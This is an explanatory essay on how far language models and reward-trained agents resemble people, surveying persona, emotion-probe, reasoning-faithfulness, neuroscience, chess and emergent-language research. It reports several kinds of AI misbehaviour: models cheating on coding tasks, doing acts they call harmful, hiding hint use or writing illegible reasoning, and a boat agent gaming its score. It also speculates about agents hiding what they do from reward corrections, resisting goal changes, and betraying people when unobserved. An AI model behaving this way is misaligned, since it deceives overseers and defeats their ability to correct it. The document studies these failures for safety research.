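Researchers who explain a language model's behaviour by the character it plays are unsure whether the character explains everything the model does. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would mean a task that Claude tends to prefer, and tails one that it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its later training, it had treated the two as about equally likely.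 The assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user.

A model might also acquire a goal that none of its characters has. If a company rewarded a model for keeping users in conversation, the model could learn to change its personality whenever a user seemed bored. Each personality might be sincere and not care about holding the user's attention, but the system as a whole would still pursue that goal. The commercial pressures Karpathy describes could work this way without making the assistant's own character any less human.

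Anthropic's "Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model" (2026) looked for human-like motives in the network's activity. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of activity that accompanied each emotion. The same patterns appeared in other situations where the emotion would fit. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the fear pattern was stronger for more dangerous doses.

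The patterns also affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model was more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, and strengthening the pattern for calm made cheating less likely. A desperate person might cheat too, so the model has picked up part of the human link between emotion and action. But its patterns mostly reflected whichever emotion mattered to the words it was about to write, whether its own character's or someone else's, whereas a person's fear involves a racing heart and can last for hours after the danger has gone. The researchers did not claim that the model feels anything.

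### What models say and what they do

If LLMs absorb ordinary human values from text, as Marblestone suggested, those values should guide their actions as well as their answers. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models often judged an act harmful when asked about it, yet did it when pursuing a task (described in UK AI Security Institute, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", October 2026).

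People do this too. In "From Jerusalem to Jericho" (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a short talk, and placed a man who seemed to need help along the route. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late. Students who were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than the others.

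A model's answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will act, though the gap between its words and actions doesn't prove that it lacks human values. The gap may also have different causes in people and models. Many of Darley and Batson's students arrived looking upset, which suggests that the man's condition still mattered to them. A model can learn from text what a decent person would say about an act, and learn separately, from rewards for finished tasks, to carry on with the task anyway. If that is what happens, human data has taught the model accurately what people value, but those values affect its actions less than they affect a person's.

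### Whether more reinforcement learning makes models less human

Developers now spend much more than they once did on post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The team that built Centaur measured its effect in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), using 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 people. Almost every model predicted human responses less well after post-training. The drop was largest for models trained to reason, at 0.14 standard deviations; psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. In the Qwen models, the drop from training to follow instructions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

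Some of this loss of resemblance comes from training models to answer correctly. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A model rewarded for correct answers will learn to say 5, and so become a worse guide to what people say. The loss was among the largest in experiments on reasoning. It was also large in experiments on how people process language, where developers have no obvious reason to want models to differ from people. The results combine all kinds of later training, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

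Studies of written reasoning give more direct evidence. "DeepSeek-R1" reports that the model that learned to reason without human examples began to mix languages in the middle of a problem. DeepSeek largely prevented this by rewarding it for sticking to one language, but the model then did slightly worse. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways that readers found hard to interpret.

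Arun Jose's "Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought" (2025) found similar illegible passages in the reasoning of several other models, which usually returned to plain language for the final answer. When Jose made one model answer from only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half, so the illegible parts apparently helped it reach correct answers. The Claude models' reasoning remained readable, which shows that heavy training does not always make reasoning illegible.

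A model's reasoning can also be in good English but omit something important that influenced its answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time. More reinforcement learning at first made the model disclose its use of hints more often, but the improvement soon stopped.

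"Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought" (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7 per cent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 per cent of the time in its answers. Models became worse at controlling their reasoning with more reinforcement learning, and that reasoning seems to become less like writing meant for a reader. People also have some trouble suppressing a thought, but they can usually keep a word out of what they write.

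Marks and colleagues would expect a model's reasoning to stay readable if the model treats it as the thoughts of its character. If the model treats it as scratch work, their account gives no reason to expect it to stay in plain language. They expect that much larger amounts of later training could give models goals and habits that don't come from any human character, as AlphaZero's training did. But they saw no clear sign of this in 2025, even though that training grew substantially that year.

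What the training rewards probably matters more than how much training there is. Centaur also had extra training after pretraining, and this improved its predictions of people in new experiments by 0.28 standard deviations. That is twice the amount by which training to reason worsened other models' predictions. Oh and Gobet also cite a 2025 study by Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward a model for predicting people's choices between gambles. The model learned to write out reasoning that made its predictions more accurate. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more like people as well as less like them, but companies that sell assistants have little reason to reward human mistakes.

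## How far a grown agent would resemble people

An LLM starts from human writing, and later training makes it slightly more or less like the people who wrote it. A grown agent doesn't start from human writing, so any likeness to people has to come from how it learns, whom it interacts with and what rewards it gets. It may still seem more likely to have a mind like ours, because it would develop as animals do, by acting and finding out what happens.

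Whether a grown agent would resemble people depends on the life it leads. One might be a household robot that starts with a few reflexes and grows up in a family, much as Turing's child machine would have grown up with its teachers. Another might be a simulated creature that gets hungry and avoids injury in a world without people. A third might be a pure reward maximiser, whose designers give it a single number to increase, such as a score or a profit.

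Some backers of the bottom-up route hope it will produce a mind unlike a human one. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the investment firm Sequoia backed David Silver's company. They ask what it means to build a mind that is "not a copy of our own", and expect the company's agents to develop "non-human strategies" for problems that people can't yet solve.

### Prediction errors in the brain

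Unrelated creatures can come to resemble each other because they face the same problem. Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes with lenses because there are few good ways to form a sharp image. There may also be few good ways to learn from delayed rewards. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of them, temporal-difference learning. Transformer points out that years passed before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system seems to use it too.

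Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how dopamine activity matches the temporal-difference error in "A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward" (1997). Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of fruit juice, sometimes just after a signal such as a light. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and future rewards are not discounted. The temporal-difference error is the reward, plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the old estimate.

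| Event | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives unexpectedly | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst of activity |
| Light comes on, after the monkey has learned what it means | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst of activity |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Activity drops |

Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) showed that these bursts can cause learning. A rat that already expects sugar after a tone learns little about a lamp that comes on with the tone, because the sugar doesn't surprise it. When the researchers made the rats' dopamine neurons fire as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn to connect the lamp with sugar.

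The match is imperfect. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) found that dopamine release in mice better fitted a different rule, which works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. The match is also less of a coincidence than it looks, because Sutton and Barto drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn.

Reward can also shape what single units in a network do. *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* (2026) describes a network that learned from rewards to make the kind of choices monkeys had made in an earlier experiment. Some of its units came to represent the value of the options, as certain neurons in the monkeys seemed to. Robert Yang, who later founded Altera, was one of the three researchers who built the network.

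These similarities would not make an agent especially human. Rats, monkeys and people all have dopamine neurons but want very different things. A household robot and a program that only maximised profit could both learn from prediction errors.

### Keeping track of position

Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells, which help them track their position from their own movements. Each grid cell fires at many points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. An animal can't work out where it is from one cell, but it can from several cells with different spacings. Suppose that in a corridor one pattern repeats every 3 metres and another every 5. A rat 7 metres along is 1 metre into a cycle of the first pattern and 2 metres into a cycle of the second. No other whole number of metres below 15 gives that combination.

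Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported that a network had learned the same solution. They trained it to track a simulated rat in a square box 2.2 metres wide, using only the rat's starting point, speed and turning. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 developed grid-like patterns. The patterns fell into three groups by spacing, with each spacing about 1.5 times the one before, a ratio within the range found in rodents. The team retrained the network 100 times and got a similar share of grid-like units each time.

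They then connected a network of this kind to an agent that learned from rewards to find goals in mazes. The agent reached the goal more often than an expert human player and took shortcuts as soon as they opened. When the researchers gave it the grid pattern for a place with no goal, it went straight there and circled the spot.

However, the grid-like units came from training the network to match activity that the researchers supplied, not from reward. This was the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in one particular spot, so the network was learning to reproduce part of an animal's brain. The grid-like patterns also appeared only when the researchers restricted the network in some way, such as by silencing a random half of the layer's units at each step.

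Later researchers found the result hard to reproduce in other networks. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to track position and that most formed no grid cells. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) mentions a concern that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that tracks its position without grid cells.

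According to Dorrell and Whittington, grid cells emerge reliably when a network has to track its position, keep different places distinct, and respect brain-like limits, such as activity that stays low and never falls below zero. Still, in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), one small change of settings cut the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3, while place-like units appeared under nearly all settings.

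A network with good grid cells may not use them as an animal does. In some of these networks, units with striped patterns track position, and the network could do this without its grid cells. In mammals, damage to the grid cells makes tracking worse. So an agent that moves around will probably represent where it is, but its designers may have no reason to impose the limits that would make it do so as a rat does.

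### Chess ideas that people missed

AlphaZero is the best-studied pure reward maximiser, and it learned without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used simple probes to search its network for human chess concepts, such as whether the king is in check or how mobile the pieces are, and found many of them. Often a concept became easy to read from the network after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

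But AlphaZero did not simply become more like a human player as it improved. Late in training, its network matched the human-written threat assessment in the chess program Stockfish less closely than before. It also did not repeat the history of human openings, but began with different ones and tried a greater variety. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar change between the layers of another strong chess network, where probes recovered human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy from the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent from the deeper ones.

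Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the ideas that people lacked. They started with positions where AlphaZero's search had compared a good line of play with a worse one. For each, they looked for a set of weights **v** that gave the network's activity **z** a higher score throughout the good line:

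**v** · **z**(good line) ≥ **v** · **z**(worse line), at every step

They also kept as many of the weights as possible at zero. For example, if a layer produced only two numbers, (3, 5) in the good line and (1, 5) in the worse one, the weights (1, 0) would give scores of 3 and 1. The second number is the same in both lines, so its weight is zero. The resulting weights are a candidate for the idea behind the good line.

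To test whether an idea could be taught, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions using that idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate ideas. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those ideas fitted the patterns in grandmasters' games at least as well as those in AlphaZero's.

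Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. The grandmaster who improved most went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the one who improved least went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmasters were not used to combining such ideas in this way. One grandmaster called a move from another puzzle useful but "not natural".

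The study had no comparison group that studied ordinary positions, and the players may only have learned to expect strange moves. It also tested only ideas that another network could learn from examples. Still, it suggests that people can understand some of a pure reward maximiser's ideas that are new to them. This may be easier in chess, where the player and the program have the same board and the same goal.

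### Languages that agents invent

Agents that have to cooperate can invent languages, but these have often been poor by human standards. In "Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog" (2017), Satwik Kottur and colleagues gave two agents a guessing game. One agent saw one of 64 possible objects, which varied in shape, colour and style, with four options for each. The other had to find out two of these properties by exchanging symbols with the first. Both received a reward when the guess was right.

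With 64 symbols available, the agent that saw the object could give each object its own symbol, like a dictionary with an entry for "blue dotted triangle" but none for "blue". The two agents did very well on familiar objects, but got both properties right only 26 per cent of the time on new ones. The researchers then cut that agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between questions, so it had to use the same four symbols for colours, shapes and styles, depending on the question. Success on new objects rose to 74 per cent.

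Other invented languages lacked features that nearly all human languages share, such as short words for common things. In "Anti-Efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication" (2019), Rita Chaabouni and colleagues found that their agents used the longest messages for the most common things. Long messages were easier to tell apart, and the agents weren't penalised for sending them. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the agents used shorter messages for the most common things.

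How closely an agent resembles people also depends on the other agents it interacts with. In "Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication" (2019), Fushan Li and Michael Bowling, a co-author of the Alberta Plan, repeatedly replaced the listening agent with an untrained one. The agents' languages became more regular, because regular languages are easier for newcomers to learn. Lukas Galke and Limor Raviv (2024) reviewed research on emergent communication and concluded that many of the differences between agents' languages and human language disappear when agents have humanlike limits, such as a restricted memory.

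Models trained on human data still need such limits. In "Searching for Structure" (2025), Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues had LLMs learn made-up languages and use them to communicate. The languages became more structured and, when passed down through generations of models, easier to learn. But in some, the same word ended up standing for too many things.

Every child has to learn human language by hearing and remembering it. Sutton hopes that a digital agent will pass on its knowledge by copying itself. A population of agents that did this would have much less need for a language that newcomers can learn, though an agent raised among people would have a reason to learn theirs.

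### An agent that circled for points

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would race well. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported the result in "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild". The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to keep hitting them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than human players'.

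A person might discover the same trick but would know that the game was supposed to be a race, whereas the agent had only the score to guide it.

Marblestone told the publication Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" by bringing models trained on human writing to market first, rather than agents that start from nothing. A misjudged reward would do far more damage if such an agent were running a hospital or a power grid. The comparison is partly fair, but LLMs also sometimes carry out acts that they call harmful when asked.

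Silver has acknowledged the danger. He endorsed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and Sutton accept that agents with long-term goals may leave people fewer chances to step in, and that moving away from human data may make agents harder to interpret.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, argues that the safeguard of adjusting the reward to keep users satisfied would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers an agent rewarded for a user's step count. It could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. The developers could correct the reward, just as the boat's developers could have given it points for passing markers along the course. Byrnes expects such corrections to work for a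 long time, until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate them and hide what it is doing.

Correcting the reward may also leave the agent's motives unchanged. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains would reward them for taking it, but they have learned to value something else. An agent could similarly learn a goal that differs from its reward, and then resist attempts to change that goal.

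In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that designers write the rewards for such agents in code, which is a poor way to express what people want. They could instead have an LLM judge the agent's actions in ordinary language, but the agent's motives would then depend on human data.

### Whether kindness has to be built in

Byrnes's deeper argument is that people's compassion ultimately depends on social rewards in the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains his division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers it. In Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he estimates that the learning part makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies rewards for things like eating when hungry, and Byrnes believes that it supplies the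 social rewards too.

He illustrates the difference with a man named Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer without social drives can learn what Ahmed wants and that queuing leads to ice cream. But it has no reason to queue unless it wants ice cream too, or to care whether Ahmed gets his. Most people would also feel some pull to do as others do and to stay on good terms with them.

If an agent without social drives learns that cooperating benefits it in 95 per cent of situations, Byrnes expects it to cooperate in those and betray people in the other 5 per cent. But his drug example shows that a learner can come to value something its rewards don't favour, so an agent that had cooperated for years might cooperate even in the 5 per cent out of habit. If its weights kept changing, though, each occasion when betrayal benefited it would weaken the habit. Continual learning, which Sutton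 considers essential, could therefore make this accidental kindness less stable.

Byrnes doesn't apply this argument in the same way to LLMs. An LLM pretrained on people's kind writing learns to write kindly, whether or not it wants anything, while a grown agent that watches someone being kind learns only what kindness looks like and what it leads to.

Byrnes would therefore build in social drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two that he thinks people have. One rewards us when we believe a friend is happy, and the other when we believe someone we admire approves of us. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering.

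Copying the good drives might not be enough. A powerful agent with only sympathy might keep everyone permanently drugged, since drugged people can be very happy. An agent might also extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or withhold it from people. The wish for approval may keep people honest partly because they could get caught, and getting caught would matter less to an agent far more powerful than anyone around it. Byrnes says nobody, including himself, has a good plan yet.

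Drives copied from animals in general would help less. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports that researchers at the University of Southern California suggest AI may need a sense of personal vulnerability. A creature that can be harmed has a basis for understanding harm to others, but a tiger can be harmed too, and that doesn't stop it from harming others. Vulnerability would still make an agent's behaviour easier to understand. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, points out that we can guess why a bird flies off or a bee stings because we also flee danger and fight back.

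Robert Yang wants machines to have emotions for a related reason. He told The Transmitter that it will be hard to work with very powerful machines unless they share some basic human qualities. Emotions help control behaviour. Moderate stress, for example, can make a person faster and more focused. Showing emotions also reveals what someone really wants, because crying is hard to fake. This last benefit might not apply to machines. An agent could learn to display whatever emotion earned it the most trust, unless its designers made the display depend directly on its inner state.

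### What an upbringing can do

Minai puts more hope in upbringing. Developers now train a model on everything and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. Minai would instead teach an agent values at every stage, starting when it can do very little. By the time the agent was powerful, it should find breaking those values intolerable.

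Animals raised by people suggest that a human upbringing would make an agent resemble people only if the agent were suited to it. Ádám Miklósi and colleagues (2003) compared dogs with hand-raised wolves. Both learned to get food from a container, which the researchers then made impossible to open. The dogs soon looked back at the person with them, while the wolves mostly kept trying by themselves. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. In nine months she learned to eat with a spoon and respond to many spoken phrases, but she never learned to speak.

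Minai's plan allows for this, since it also calls for inborn traits that make an agent easier to teach. Engineers can choose those traits, whereas the Kelloggs couldn't choose Gua's. Minai still expects such agents to be alien in many ways. They may be able to copy their own minds, and they won't have animal family ties or age as we do. Byrnes likewise warns that human drives have only worked in a human body and culture, and at human speed.

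### Likely similarities and a way to test them

The table sets out which similarities the evidence makes likely for each kind of grown agent.

| Grown agent | Behaviour | Inner workings | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised among people | Human language and many human habits | Learning from prediction errors, and many concepts that people have words for | Humanlike only if it has social drives as well as a good upbringing |
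| Animal-like drives, no people | Searching for food, avoiding danger and perhaps fighting, but no human language | Learning from prediction errors, and some way of tracking its position | Easy for people to understand, but without concern for them |
| Pure reward maximiser | Humanlike where a task has few good solutions | Some human concepts, mixed with unfamiliar ones | Its reward, or something it has learned to pursue instead |

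An experiment could separate the effects of human company from those of drives. Researchers would raise copies of one untrained network in a simulated village, some among characters controlled by real people and others without any people. Within each group, some would have only bodily needs, some would also have rewards for sympathy and approval, and some would have a single score to maximise. The researchers would raise several agents under each set of conditions, in case chance made a big difference.

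Researchers could then give each agent a box it couldn't open and see whether it turned to a person for help. Probes could show which human concepts the agent had learned. To test its motives, researchers would let it discover a way to gain reward by harming a villager, and give it good evidence that nobody would find out.

Byrnes would expect the agents without social drives to take the opportunity, however well they had behaved while people were watching. To test Minai's idea, the researchers could give some agents moral lessons from the start and others the same lessons only after they had become capable. If Minai is right, the agents taught early should refuse more often. The researchers should repeat the test after months of further learning, because an agent that refused at first might stop once it had learned what it gave up by being kind.
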